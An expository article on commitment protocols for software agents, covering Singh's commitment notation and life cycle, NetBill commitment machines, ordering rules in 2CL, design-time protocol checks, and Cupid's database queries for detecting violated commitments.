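# Commitment protocols for software agents and how to check compliance with them

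## Commitments between agents and why conduct can be checked against them

A commitment protocol specifies how software agents interact, where an agent is a program that acts and exchanges messages on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. The protocol defines each message as creating, fulfilling or ending a commitment, which is something one agent owes another. Researchers on multiagent systems developed the idea from the 1990s onwards, mostly with business dealings in mind, such as quotes, orders, payments and deliveries. Because the protocol defines how each message affects commitments, anyone with a record of the messages can judge whether an agent did what it had committed to do, without access to the agent's code.

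Such access is rarely available, because agents that trade with one another usually belong to different parties. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), an AI agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay, and each retailer decides whether to admit such agents. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for coordinating agents across organisations, defines a setting as multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have at least one agent and none has authority over the others' agents. Agents in that setting may have different goals, and some may have a reason to misreport.

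Many software agents are now language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model that can call tools. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes how to build one for bargaining. A written prompt contains the agent's private valuation of what is for sale, and a tool lets the agent send messages in a fixed format. Neither negotiator sees the other's prompt or reasoning, so each can judge the other only by its messages. The same restriction is a stated design goal of A2A, a protocol that connects agents from different makers.

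An older tradition defined a message's meaning by the beliefs and intentions of the agents exchanging it. No outsider can inspect those, so a receiver could never show that a sender had misused a message.

In *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, Chopra and Singh (2012) argue that the designer of an open system, which principals join and leave as they please, can specify only how the members interact and must let others build each member. In one of their examples, a health insurer must refund a mistaken payment within 30 days of notice. The insurer can send the refund at any time in that window, by whatever internal process it likes. If the 30 days pass without a refund, the agency that funded the payment knows to hold the insurer accountable.

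### The parts of a commitment and its life

The standard notation C(x, y, r, u) means that agent x commits to agent y that if r holds, u will hold. Here x is the debtor, y the creditor, r the antecedent and u the consequent. Munindar Singh, the computer scientist behind much of this work, gives the example "If you pay, I will deliver the goods." *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) treats the conditional form as basic. An unconditional commitment is the special case in which r is true.

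The creditor need not be the one who benefits. When a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the merchant is the creditor, and the customer appears only in the consequent. The creditor's identity matters because the creditor can release the debtor from the commitment.

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) uses an earlier four-place notation, C(x, y, G, p), where p is the condition that the debtor must bring about and G is the group within which the commitment arises. An online marketplace is a typical G because its rules apply to buyer and seller and it handles their disputes. The notation with r and u leaves G out, but the group still matters whenever somebody has to decide the penalty for breaking a commitment.

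A commitment begins when the debtor creates it, normally by sending a message. It is then conditional, so the debtor does not yet owe the consequent. If the antecedent comes to hold, the commitment is detached and the consequent is now due. If the consequent comes to hold, the commitment is discharged. If a detached commitment can no longer be discharged in time, the debtor has violated it. If the antecedent does not come to hold in time, the commitment expires without being violated.

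Singh's 2008 logic puts two of these steps as rules about active commitments. Discharge is u → ¬C(r, u): once u holds, there is no longer an active commitment to bring it about. Detachment can happen piece by piece:

C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u)

A pharmacy commits to deliver medicine if the customer shows a prescription (r) and pays (s). Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver if the customer pays. If s is replaced with "true", this rule gives ordinary detachment in one step. Singh points out that r ∧ s means both conditions hold at the same moment, while a real customer may show the prescription on Monday and pay on Tuesday. The rule therefore needs an extra assumption for promises of action.

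The definition allows a commitment to be discharged before it is detached. For example, a merchant that ships before the customer pays has discharged its commitment early.

A debtor can also end a commitment by cancelling it. In the life cycle that Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013) use in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, cancelling a conditional commitment terminates it, while cancelling a detached one violates it. The creditor can release the debtor, which terminates the commitment without a violation. In Singh's 1999 list, the group G can also grant a release. The list also includes delegation, which gives a commitment a new debtor, and assignment, which gives it a new creditor.

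The rule about who may release an agent from a commitment matters when other people are present. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this rule in a busy work channel, where a chat agent owes an action to one member, the creditor. A direct, implied or relayed cancellation then appears. If the agent asks the creditor about it, the creditor may answer that the promise still stands.

### One sale, step by step

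For example, in a small purchase, a merchant quotes a price, a customer orders and pays, and the merchant ships. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) represents the merchant's side as a commitment. The quote creates the commitment, payment within ten time units of the quote detaches it, and shipment within five time units of the payment discharges it. In the paper's version, a separate shipper sends the goods, but the merchant is still the debtor. In the notation above, the commitment is C(merchant, customer, pay, ship).

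The order also needs a meaning, and a natural one is the mirror image, C(customer, merchant, ship, pay), which commits the customer to pay if the merchant ships. Singh notes that such pairs are common in business protocols. One run of the sale might then go as follows.

| Time | Event | What the merchant owes | What the customer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merchant quotes a price | To ship, if the customer pays by time 10 | Nothing |
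| 2 | Customer orders | The same | To pay, if the merchant ships |
| 4 | Customer pays | To ship by time 9, outright | Nothing: the payment discharged its commitment |
| 7 | Merchant ships | Nothing: the shipment discharged its commitment | Nothing |

Small changes to the run change who is at fault. If the customer orders and then never pays, the merchant's commitment expires at time 10 and neither party has violated anything. The customer's commitment was never detached, because the merchant never shipped. If the parties find this too lenient and want an order to bind the customer to pay first, they have to give the order that meaning from the start. If the merchant instead ships at time 3, trusting the customer, the merchant is not at fault and the customer is unconditionally committed to pay.

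The merchant can cancel at time 3, before the customer pays, without violating anything, but cancelling at time 5, after the payment, is a violation. If the customer releases the merchant at time 5, there is no violation, but the merchant doesn't owe a refund, because neither commitment covers one. A refund requires a further commitment, such as the one Meneguzzi and colleagues include for goods that the customer sends back.

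According to Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later retrospective on the field, an agent complies with a protocol if no run of the protocol ends with that agent as the debtor of a detached commitment it has not discharged. Checking the merchant's compliance requires knowing the quote, the payment, the shipment and their times, but not what the merchant was thinking. An observer who saw only some of the messages might be unable to reach a verdict.

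### Private resolve, promises and claims

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers working on planning used the word "commitment" for a single agent's attachment to a course of action. They advised keeping such commitments few to leave options open. Singh calls this psychological commitment and distinguishes it from social commitment, the kind discussed above, which one agent has to another.

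An agent can be committed to doing something without having it as a goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane is committed to seating each of the 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. It expects some of them to stay away, and it pays compensation if too many turn up. The airline's goals are private, but each commitment is between the airline and a passenger, so a passenger left at the gate can complain without proving anything about the airline's plans.

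The same line separates a commitment from the debtor's way of keeping it. Singh imagines a merchant that has committed to supply a certain make of cello string for payment. The merchant has to pick one from stock, perhaps the oldest, the newest, or the one nearest the ladder. If the commitment specified the oldest, the customer could not tell whether the merchant had complied, and the merchant would have to track the age of every string it holds. Conduct can be checked against commitments only if they are about things the other side can see, and the notation C(x, y, r, u) does not guarantee that.

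Singh also distinguishes two kinds of social commitment. A practical commitment is to bring something about, while a dialectical commitment is to the truth of a statement, as when a party takes a position in an argument. A price quote can be either, depending on convention. A broker's stock quote to a trader is normally a claim about the last price at which the stock traded, while a merchant's quote to a customer is normally an offer to sell at the quoted price. How long an offer lasts also depends on convention, perhaps 30 days for a quote between businesses and perhaps a minute for an airline fare.

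In Singh's 2008 semantics, dialectical and practical commitments differ formally in their consequents. The consequent of a dialectical commitment is the set of moments at which the statement is true. The consequent of a practical commitment is a set of periods of time, each ending with the condition holding, which are the possible ways of bringing it about. If the merchant in the running example also tells the customer that the item is in its warehouse, it takes on a dialectical commitment in addition to its practical commitment to ship. The merchant is committed to the claim even if it does not believe it. But checking the claim requires information about the warehouse that the messages of the sale may not contain.

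### The dispute with Castelfranchi

The social notion of commitment has two main sources. Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, argued in 1995 that one agent's commitment to another is distinct from an individual commitment that several agents happen to share. Singh had separated social from psychological commitment in 1991, and the 1999 ontology defined the idea and listed its operations. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises by language-model agents, starts from this still-used definition and adds a time window and a condition for release.

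Singh and Castelfranchi agree that social relations do not reduce to mental states, but they disagree about how much else a commitment requires. According to Singh, Castelfranchi requires that the creditor have the promised condition as a goal, that both sides know this of each other, and that the creditor accept the commitment before it exists. Part of the concern is that a debtor who can create a commitment alone can threaten the creditor by "committing" to harm it. A creditor with the power to refuse would prevent such a commitment from being created.

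Singh holds that a commitment exists once the debtor declares it under the right conventions. Singh's example is a letter offering a student a research post. The offer binds the sender once the letter is posted, and the student may decline it or claim it later. If the letter is lost, the sender escapes the commitment only because nobody else knows of it, and anyone who produced the letter could prove the commitment. On threats, Singh argues that a malicious agent can do harm whether or not the victim accepts anything, and that a creditor can ignore an unwelcome commitment or release the debtor. Singh also thinks that a rule requiring acceptance has no term for the state between a merchant's quote and the customer's reply, when the merchant is already committed.

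Where acceptance does matter, one-sided commitments can express it by nesting:

C(merchant, customer, C(customer, merchant, ship, pay), ship)

Here the merchant commits to ship if the customer commits to pay on shipment. The customer's order then detaches the merchant's commitment, so the protocol needs no separate rule about acceptance.

Singh's position is more economical, but the disagreement matters less than the length of the argument suggests, because an acceptance is a message like any other and can be recorded in a log. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) in effect adopts Castelfranchi's position, since it treats a request as only a proposal until the other party accepts the same version of it. It also counts a commitment as discharged only when the agent that delegated the task has verified the evidence. This rule departs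 further from Singh's 1999 paper, which argues that discharge should be judged by what happened in the world and not in any agent's mind.

Singh and Castelfranchi disagree in a similar way about cancellation. Singh lets a debtor cancel at will and leaves the consequences to the group. For example, a marketplace might excuse a merchant that cancels and gives a refund after a tsunami destroys the factory, but expel one that cancels because the price has gone up. Castelfranchi thinks debtors are less free to cancel, and that a debtor that does so must not oppose the creditor's complaints. Singh would let each group's rules decide whether the debtor has this obligation. Singh also argues that blocking cancellation until the creditor agrees would take away the agents' autonomy, and that designers should instead penalize cancellation afterwards.

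Researchers disagree about whether commitments should be defined by agents' mental states, which affects whether compliance can be checked. Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, holds that individual social action and mind are the real foundation of all sociality, and that one agent's adoption of another's goal is a basic ingredient of social commitment. This view helps explain why agents make commitments and why others rely on them, which a record of messages does not. As a definition, though, it would make the existence of a commitment depend on facts that no counterparty can establish.

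Singh's counterexample is a friend who promises a lift to the airport and does not come. The friend is trustworthy and meant no deceit; perhaps there was an emergency. Everybody would still say the friend broke the promise, even before knowing why. On this view, a merchant that never meant to ship and one whose van broke down have violated the same commitment, and their reasons matter only when the marketplace decides how to respond.

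## Giving each message a meaning in commitments

A merchant and a customer can hold each other to a message only if they have agreed beforehand what it commits its sender to. To write down that agreement, the designer first names the roles, here merchant and customer, and lists the messages each can send. The designer then states which facts each message makes true and which operations it performs on commitments, and finally how a run may properly end. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) count a run as complete if no agent has an unconditional commitment left to fulfill. Conditional commitments may remain, so a run can be complete even if the customer never accepted a quote.

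### The six operations

The operations come from Singh's 1999 ontology. Yolum and Singh restate them in the event calculus, a logic for describing which conditions events start and stop, and specify which agent has to perform each one.

| Operation | Performed by | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment comes into force | The merchant quotes a price |
| Discharge | Debtor | The consequent comes to hold and the commitment ends | The merchant ships |
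| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends unfulfilled | The merchant calls off a paid order and commits to a refund |
| Release | Creditor | The commitment ends and the debtor is free | The customer tells the merchant not to ship after all |
| Delegate | Debtor | The commitment ends and a new debtor owes the same thing | The customer passes the payment to its bank |
| Assign | Creditor | The commitment ends and the debtor owes the same thing to a new creditor | The merchant sells the customer's debt to a finance company |

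An operation is not the same thing as a message. One message can perform several operations, and discharge needs no announcement at all.

Yolum and Singh note that a debtor who cancels a commitment usually takes on another to compensate, and they leave further limits on cancelling to each domain. Chopra and Singh give one such limit in *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines*. By default a debtor cannot cancel, but a customer who receives damaged goods may return them and cancel its commitment to pay. Their logic allows new information to overturn a default, so a designer can add the exception without rewriting the rule. When they asked a reasoning program for a run of at most three steps that ends with the goods returned, it found one in which the customer accepts, the merchant sends goods that turn out to be damaged, and the customer returns them and cancels.

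Yolum and Singh's definition of delegation is flawed because it lets a debtor, acting alone, transfer its commitment to a third agent that has sent no message. Read literally, the definition lets a customer make its bank liable for a payment just by saying so.

### Requests and acceptance

Fornara and Colombetti (2003), in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, avoid this problem in their treatment of requests. They define a small library of message types that keep the same meaning in every protocol. A request creates a commitment with the receiver as debtor. This commitment starts in a state called unset, in which it binds nobody. The receiver can accept it, which turns it into an ordinary conditional commitment, or reject it, which cancels it. The receiver can also do what was requested without accepting first. If the request has a time limit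 and the receiver does not respond in time, the commitment lapses. A promise needs no unset stage because its sender is the debtor.

One agent can draft a commitment for another, but only the agent that would become the debtor can put it into effect. If delegation worked the same way, a customer who delegated a payment to a bank would still owe it until the bank agreed to take it over.

A proposal combines a request with a promise. A customer proposing to pay in return for shipment requests the commitment C(merchant, customer, pay, ship) and promises to pay if the merchant takes it on. Once the merchant accepts, it must ship if the customer pays, and the customer must pay unconditionally. A customer that sends this proposal takes more risk than one whose order commits it to pay only on shipment.

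An acceptance can also have its own condition. In Fornara and Colombetti's English auction, each bid is a proposal, and the auctioneer accepts the highest bid so far on condition that it accepts no higher one later. If it later accepts a higher bid, the condition becomes false and the earlier commitment lapses without a violation. The auctioneer can therefore commit to one bidder after another and still have only one sale to honour.

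### NetBill as a commitment machine

The field's standard example is NetBill, a protocol from the 1990s for selling software and documents over the internet. In its simplified form, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then delivers the goods in encrypted form, the customer sends an electronic payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the decryption key. As a finite state machine (a set of states and the permitted moves between them), the protocol is a single line of seven states. Any other order violates the protocol, even if it would suit both parties.

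In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh replace the sequence of states with a list of meanings. A commitment machine specifies the meanings a state can have, the effect of each message, and which of those meanings a run may end in. The moves between states follow logically from combining the current state with the effect of the next message, so the machine does not specify them.

| Message | Sender | Fact it makes true | Commitments it creates |
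|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer | request | None |
| Quote | Merchant | None | C(merchant, customer, accept, goods) and C(merchant, customer, pay, receipt) |
| Accept | Customer | None | C(customer, merchant, goods, pay) |
| Goods | Merchant | goods | C(merchant, customer, pay, receipt) |
| Payment order | Customer | pay | None |
| Receipt | Merchant | receipt | None |

In the quote's row, "accept" stands for the commitment in the row below, so the merchant's commitment to deliver has the nested form described earlier. In the usual run, the customer accepts and the merchant then owes the goods. Delivery discharges that commitment and detaches the customer's, so the customer owes the payment. After the customer pays, the merchant owes a receipt, and once the merchant sends it, nobody owes anything. A run may also end because the merchant ignores a request or the customer ignores a quote.

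The table does not fix the order of the messages, so it allows several runs that the fixed sequence ruled out. The merchant can send an unrequested quote as an advertisement. The customer can accept without seeing a quote, because it trusts the merchant or does not care about the price. Once the goods arrive, the customer owes the payment, a state that the fixed sequence also passes through.

The merchant can also send the goods first, as software sellers do with trial versions. It is then committed to sending a receipt if the customer pays, but the customer has no commitments because it has not accepted anything. If the customer stops there, neither party has violated a commitment, and the merchant has given away only an encrypted file. If the customer pays, the merchant's commitment becomes unconditional, and sending the receipt completes the run.

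An agent that can reason about commitments can look for such runs itself. Yolum and Singh gave NetBill's rules to a planning program and asked it for runs from an empty initial state to one in which the merchant has delivered and the customer owes payment. The program returned two runs, one with a quote, an acceptance and then the goods, and the other without the quote.

A legal move may still be foolish. For example, a merchant that has sent goods nobody ordered can then send the receipt before any payment. Sending the receipt ends the merchant's commitment, but the customer now has both the file and the key and owes nothing.

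### Compiling the machine, and what gets lost

An agent needs a logical reasoner to work out the consequences of each message during a run, and many agents lack one. Yolum and Singh therefore show how to compile a commitment machine into an ordinary finite state machine. Each listed meaning becomes a state. From any state, a message leads to the strongest listed meaning that follows from that state and the message's effect, if this adds something new.

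Yolum and Singh prove that the compiled machine is deterministic, so a message never leads from one state to two different ones. They also prove that it is sound, meaning that it never produces a run that the commitment machine forbids. To make it complete, so that it can reproduce the effect of every run that the commitment machine allows, they require the list of meanings to include combinations such as "request and offer". After a request and then a quote, both "request" and "offer" hold, and neither implies the other. If the list contained only those two meanings, neither would be the strongest, and the compiled machine would have no move for a quote that answers a request.

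The designer still has to think of the right meanings. Yolum and Singh list eight for NetBill, but none covers the case where the goods have arrived and the customer has neither accepted nor paid, so the run that starts with the goods would need another. Chopra and Singh draw an extended NetBill machine like one a designer might compile from their rules. It has nine states and thirteen moves, compared with seven states and six moves in the fixed version.

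A compiled machine runs quickly and in constant memory, but it no longer contains any commitments. If a run stops after the quote and the acceptance, the commitment machine shows that the merchant owes the goods, while the compiled one shows only that the run stopped where it should not have. Chopra and Singh add that defaults, such as the rule against cancelling, are not apparent in a state machine either. The compiled machine also drops messages that change nothing, so its runs match the original's only in where they begin and end. An agent can safely act on the compiled machine, but judging the agent's conduct requires the original.

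In *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems*, Singh (2007) later judged that the early commitment machines were not general or rigorous enough, and extended them to protocols that never terminate.

### Is the order too free?

Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo, in *Behavior-Oriented Commitment-based Protocols*, object that commitment protocols give agents too much freedom, because agents may act in any order as long as they eventually discharge their commitments. In their example, a protocol that defines a handshake only as meaning "agreement reached" does not stop somebody from shaking hands before the negotiation has begun, which would confuse the other side. Some procedures exist largely to impose an order. Members of a parliamentary assembly, for example, may speak only when they have the floor and vote only after the chair calls the vote. Without those rules, they would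 lose the guarantees the procedure is meant to provide.

A conditional commitment cannot specify the order in which actions occur. Under C(customer, merchant, goods, pay), the customer commits to paying the merchant if the goods are delivered, but can still pay before delivery and so discharge the commitment early. Preconditions on messages can specify the order. In Yolum and Singh's 2002 version of NetBill, for example, a payment order counts as payment only if the goods have already arrived. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2011), in *Constitutive and Regulative Specifications of Commitment Protocols*, give two reasons for not relying on preconditions. Preconditions mix the rules about order into the definitions of the messages, so that changing one means changing the other. They also make it impossible to breach those rules, when the designer might prefer to allow a breach and penalize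 it.

Baldoni and colleagues instead write the ordering rules as a separate list, in a language called 2CL. The rules relate facts and commitments to each other and normally do not mention messages. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) illustrates the benefit with the rule "paid before sent". If a shop that took only cash starts to take cards, the designer adds a card message that makes "paid" true, and the rule applies unchanged.

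The most useful operator for NetBill is "before". The rule "A before B" means ¬B U A in temporal logic: B stays false until A becomes true, and B need never become true at all. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2012), in *A Generalized Commitment Machine for 2CL Protocols and its Implementation*, include this rule for NetBill:

quote before (C(customer, merchant, goods, pay) ∨ C(customer, merchant, true, pay))

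Under this rule, the customer must not be committed to pay, conditionally or outright, until the merchant has quoted a price. The run (accept, goods, payment, receipt) breaks the rule at its first message, which creates C(customer, merchant, goods, pay) without a quote. The run remains in breach even though both parties later discharge every commitment they made.

Two more rules complete their version of NetBill. The customer may pay only after the merchant has sent the goods and committed to sending a receipt, which rules out paying in advance. The merchant must send a receipt after every payment, never before it. The three rules together still let the merchant send an unrequested quote or start by sending the goods, so the protocol keeps most of its flexibility.

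Their software explores every state that the messages can reach and marks those that break a rule. It does not remove them, because an agent may still choose to enter such a state and risk a penalty. They assume that a fact, once true, stays true, so the software can check each state on its own. If a rule requires A before B, any state where B holds and A does not breaks the rule. A broken ordering rule can therefore show up in the middle of a run, whereas an unkept commitment without a deadline shows up only at the end.

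Ordering rules have a weakness: unlike commitments, they have no debtor. Suppose a physician's referral must precede a surgeon's procedure, and the surgeon operates first. Marengo and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the physician was responsible for referring first or the surgeon for waiting. They propose putting the order inside a commitment, as in C(x, y, true, a before b), so that x is accountable to y for the order as well as for the two events. An agent should take on such a commitment only if it has enough control over both events, either through its own actions or through commitments other agents have made to it.

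A 2CL rule can also require the merchant to commit to selling once the customer has committed to buying. This seems to let one agent commit another. Baldoni and colleagues reply that the rules are public, so the merchant could read them before joining and accepted them by joining. That is a reasonable answer for a marketplace with published terms, but the merchant gives up the ability to turn down each customer separately, which it would have under Fornara and Colombetti's definition of a request.

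Fornara and Colombetti fix the order of messages with a diagram that shows which message may follow which. Baldoni and colleagues consider this too rigid. Fornara and Colombetti expected most practical agents to be simple programs that follow a protocol without reasoning about it. If so, checking the protocol in advance matters more than leaving agents room to improvise.

### Errors that a designer can catch before use

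Fornara and Colombetti list several conditions for a sound protocol. Any message the diagram permits must make sense at that point, so the merchant may not "accept" when there is no request to accept. When a run ends, every commitment must have been fulfilled, cancelled or violated.

Yolum (2007), in *Design time analysis of multiagent protocols*, develops checks that a program can run on the protocol alone. These checks matter for fairness as well as smooth running, since nobody should blame an agent for breaking a commitment that the protocol gave it no way to keep. Yolum's main example is the Contract Net, in which a manager invites proposals for a task. The invitation commits the manager to accept or reject any proposal it receives, and a proposal commits its sender to deliver a result if the manager accepts.

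The program first builds a graph with a point for every possible unconditional commitment and an arrow for every operation the protocol allows on it. Discharge leads to one end point, while cancellation and release lead to another. Delegation and assignment lead to a new commitment with its own arrows.

The simplest error is a commitment with no arrows leading out of it. If NetBill's designer forgot the receipt message, for example, a merchant that had been paid would owe a receipt but be unable to send one. A less obvious error is an endless loop. If two participants in the Contract Net can only delegate a task to each other, each message changes the state but the task never gets done. The program finds both errors by searching for a path from every commitment to an end point, in time proportional to the number of arrows. However, cancellation counts as a way out, so a protocol that let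 the merchant cancel but gave it no way to ship would pass the check.

Commitments can also conflict. For example, a participant might commit both to sending a proposal and to not sending one. Yolum allows such conflicts because agents do sometimes overcommit. The protocol is faulty only if discharge is the only operation available for both commitments, because then the participant cannot get out of either. The program compares every pair of commitments, and the designer can repair a faulty pair by allowing cancellation or release for one of them.

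The remaining check is for single points of failure. Yolum's version of the Contract Net passes the test for dead ends and loops but fails this one. The manager's commitment to answer proposals has only one operation, discharge, so if the manager cannot answer, the protocol has no other way forward. A protocol is fault-tolerant only if each commitment can reach discharge by at least two routes that have no intermediate commitments in common. Two operations per commitment are not enough, because both might lead to the same unreliable agent.

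Yolum also defines a weaker property, recoverability, for organisations in which superiors supervise delegated work. If an agent delegates a task and the new debtor fails, the first agent notices and delegates the task to somebody else. This fits badly with the definition of delegation that Yolum uses, under which the first agent's commitment ends when it delegates the task. The agent then has no commitment left to delegate again, so a protocol that relies on this kind of recovery has to keep the original debtor responsible.

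## Writing conditions and deadlines that a log can settle

A merchant and a customer can disagree about whether a parcel fulfilled a particular order even if their protocol passes all of Yolum's checks. Suppose the customer buys figs on Monday and jam on Tuesday, pays for both, and receives one parcel. Under C(merchant, customer, pay, ship), "pay" and "ship" are both true, so the merchant appears to have met all its commitments. This happens because the formula doesn't specify the item, price, quantity or date.

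*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a language that can express all of these. The designer writes a commitment in terms of messages that the parties' databases already record, and each state of the commitment becomes a database query. A merchant can then list every commitment it has violated, with the details of each sale.

### Instances and keys

Chopra and Singh separate a commitment as written, which they call a schema, from its instances. A merchant writes "if you pay for what I quoted, I will ship it" once, and each quote it sends creates an instance. A busy merchant may have thousands of instances at once, some discharged, some violated and many still waiting for a payment.

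Anyone judging the merchant has to tell these instances apart, and the obvious way is to number them. *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, an earlier paper on deadlines by Mallya, Yolum and Singh, does this with the notation C(id, x, y, p). If an agent promises twice to pay $5, the two numbers keep the promises distinct, so that a single payment does not count as fulfilling both.

Nothing connects the numbers to the dealings they stand for. When a payment of $5 arrives, the number alone doesn't show which promise the payment settles. Chopra and Singh also argue, more theoretically, that an agent that has committed to deliver figs and to deliver jam should be able to infer a commitment to deliver both, but if the three commitments have unrelated numbers, they appear unrelated.

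Cupid identifies an instance from the data instead. Each type of message has its own table with a key, a field whose value picks out exactly one row. When the key of one table appears in another, it links the two rows. The tables for the running sale example are below. Every row also contains the IDs of both parties and a timestamp.

| Message | Sender | Key | Link to | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
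| Quote | Merchant | Quote ID | None | Item, unit price |
| Order | Customer | Order ID | Quote | Quantity, address |
| Payment | Customer | Payment ID | Order | Amount |
| Shipment | Merchant | Shipment ID | Order | Address |
| Refund | Merchant | Refund ID | Payment | Amount |

A payment can be traced to one order, and that order to one quote. Without such links, a commitment created for a fig could be discharged with jam, an example from *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019).

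### Drafts that go wrong

Before introducing Cupid, Chopra and Singh go through a series of drafts in ordinary logic, all of them commitments from merchant to customer. The first, C(paid, delivered), leaves out the item and the price. The natural repair is to add them as variables:

∀price ∀item C(paid(price), delivered(item))

"∀item" means "for every item", so a merchant with a catalogue of 200 items would owe all 200 to a customer who pays any price at all. Replacing it with "∃item", meaning "for some item", makes the commitment too weak, because the merchant could then discharge it by delivering any item.

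Both drafts fail because the item appears only in the consequent, so the payment does not determine it. The next draft puts the item in the payment as well:

∀price ∀item C(paid(price, item), delivered(item))

The merchant owes the item that the customer paid for. Chopra and Singh give each payment and delivery an ID and make each delivery refer to its payment, so two purchases of the same item at the same price count as two instances.

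The logic is now sound, but no merchant should agree to these terms. The customer's payment sets both the item and the price, so a customer could buy a piano by paying 1. The merchant also can't ship before the customer pays, because the delivery has to refer to the payment.

The repaired version adds the merchant's offer:

C(offered(oID, item, price) ∧ paid(pID, oID, price), delivered(dID, oID, item))

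Here oID, pID and dID are the IDs of the offer, the payment and the delivery. The commitment applies to every offer and payment, and some delivery must follow. The merchant now chooses the item and the price, and the customer must pay that price. Because the delivery refers to the offer, the merchant can deliver at any time after making the offer.

If the delivery refers to pID instead of oID, the commitment becomes a standing offer in which each payment requires its own delivery, so a customer who pays twice is owed two boxes instead of one.

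### Three clauses and five queries

The repaired draft still has the offer in the antecedent, along with the payment. Cupid puts the event that creates an instance in a separate clause, so a commitment has create, detach and discharge clauses. The sale in King and colleagues' *Tosca* is a Cupid commitment with deadlines but no price condition. Chopra and Singh's main example, DiscountQuote, adds a price condition that lets the customer pay as little as 90% of the amount due.

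| Clause | Event |
|---|---|
| Create | Quote |
| Detach | Order and Payment[0, Quote + 10], where amount ≥ 0.9 × unit price × quantity |
| Discharge | Shipment[0, Payment + 5] |

The brackets give the interval in which the event must occur. An interval includes its left end but not its right, so a payment exactly ten days after the quote is late. If the designer omits an end, Cupid uses 0 for the left end or infinity for the right. Because the order is in the detach clause, one quote can cover many orders, each with its own payment and shipment. Moving the order to the create clause would tie each instance to a single order.

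Three operators combine events. X ⊓ Y ("and") pairs the matching rows of X and Y and gives each pair the later of the two dates. X ⊔ Y ("or") needs only one of the two events and, if both have occurred, takes the earlier date. X ⊖ Y ("except") returns the rows of X for which no matching Y occurred within Y's interval. An absence has no date of its own, so Cupid dates it to the deadline that Y missed, or to X's date if that is later.

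With c, r and u standing for the create, detach and discharge clauses, the five states are:

| State | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The create event has occurred | c |
| Detached | The create and detach events have both occurred | c ⊓ r |
| Discharged | The discharge event has occurred, along with the create event or the detach event | (c ⊓ u) ⊔ (r ⊓ u) |
| Expired | The create event has occurred, but the detach event failed to occur in its interval | c ⊖ r |
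| Violated | The create and detach events have occurred, but the discharge event failed to occur in its interval | (c ⊓ r) ⊖ u |

A database can run these queries with standard operations. For "except", the main one is the antijoin, R ▷ S, which keeps the rows of R that have no matching row in S. The query for violations therefore starts from the detached instances and removes each one that has a timely shipment.

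An instance can appear in several of the five lists. A violated instance stays in the detached list, because detachment is a dated event that later events don't undo. Chopra and Singh contrast this with a design by Montali and colleagues, which inserts a commitment into the database and later deletes it. It is unclear how anyone could query such a database for the commitment's history. Cupid instead stores only the messages and computes the commitments from them.

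The 2015 rules handle early shipment badly. Shipment[0, Payment + 5] selects a shipment only if there has been a payment, so if a merchant ships on day 3, before the customer has paid, the query does not count the commitment as discharged until the payment occurs. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the rule so that the deadline matters only once the payment has occurred. It also shortens the definition of discharged to c ⊓ u. The longer version could return a commitment that nobody had created, if its detach and discharge events both occurred.

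### Safe and well-identified commitments

A query is safe if it always returns a finite answer from a finite database. The "except" operator could break this, because a query for all the payments that did not occur would have an infinite answer. Cupid therefore allows "except" only in the form "X except Y", whose answer can't contain more instances than X does. Chopra and Singh prove that every Cupid query is safe. A safe query can still return the wrong list, and the merchant may still be unable to keep the commitment.

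A commitment is well-identified if keys link each detachment to exactly one creation, and each discharge to exactly one creation or detachment. DiscountQuote is well-identified, but it wouldn't be if the payment table had no order ID, because nothing would show which order a payment was for. According to Chopra and Singh, the query for detached instances would then always return no results. They call such a commitment vacuous and state a theorem that every commitment that is not well-identified is vacuous.

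With the queries as defined, a missing key can apparently produce false matches, which are harder to notice than an empty list. The queries match rows on every field name that two tables share, and orders and payments share the merchant and customer IDs as well as the order ID. Without the order ID, a payment would match every order between the same two parties, so a single payment could detach the merchant's commitment on several orders at once.

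Matching on shared names also applies to the address field, which orders and shipments both have, so a parcel sent to the wrong address does not discharge the commitment. The customer probably wants this, but a parcel sent to the right address would also fail to match if the merchant's software wrote "Street" where the customer had written "St."

Cardoso, Montali and Calvanese (2019), in *Representing and Querying Norm States Using Temporal Ontology-Based Data Access*, criticise this kind of matching in Custard, a successor to Cupid that Chopra and Singh (2016) extended to prohibitions, authorizations and powers. Older databases were not designed with commitments in mind, and their field names may not match. Some conditions also depend on two values being different. In Cardoso and colleagues' example, a health-data provider sends access credentials to one company and a different company uses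 them. Custard's matching can't express the comparison needed to find such cases, and Custard has no clause in which a designer could declare the misuse a violation.

Both objections seem right, and they matter most to a firm that wants to run these queries on the database it already has. Cardoso and colleagues also object that Custard does not represent what an authorization is about, so two authorizations between the same parties would look alike. This objection is less convincing, because the row that creates each authorization has its own key.

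### Why a violation needs a deadline

Suppose DiscountQuote's discharge clause were "Shipment", with no time limit. The customer paid on day 8, it is now day 500, and the merchant has not shipped. If the merchant ships on day 501, the commitment is discharged. However long the log is, a later shipment could still discharge the commitment, so no finite log can prove that the merchant has violated it.

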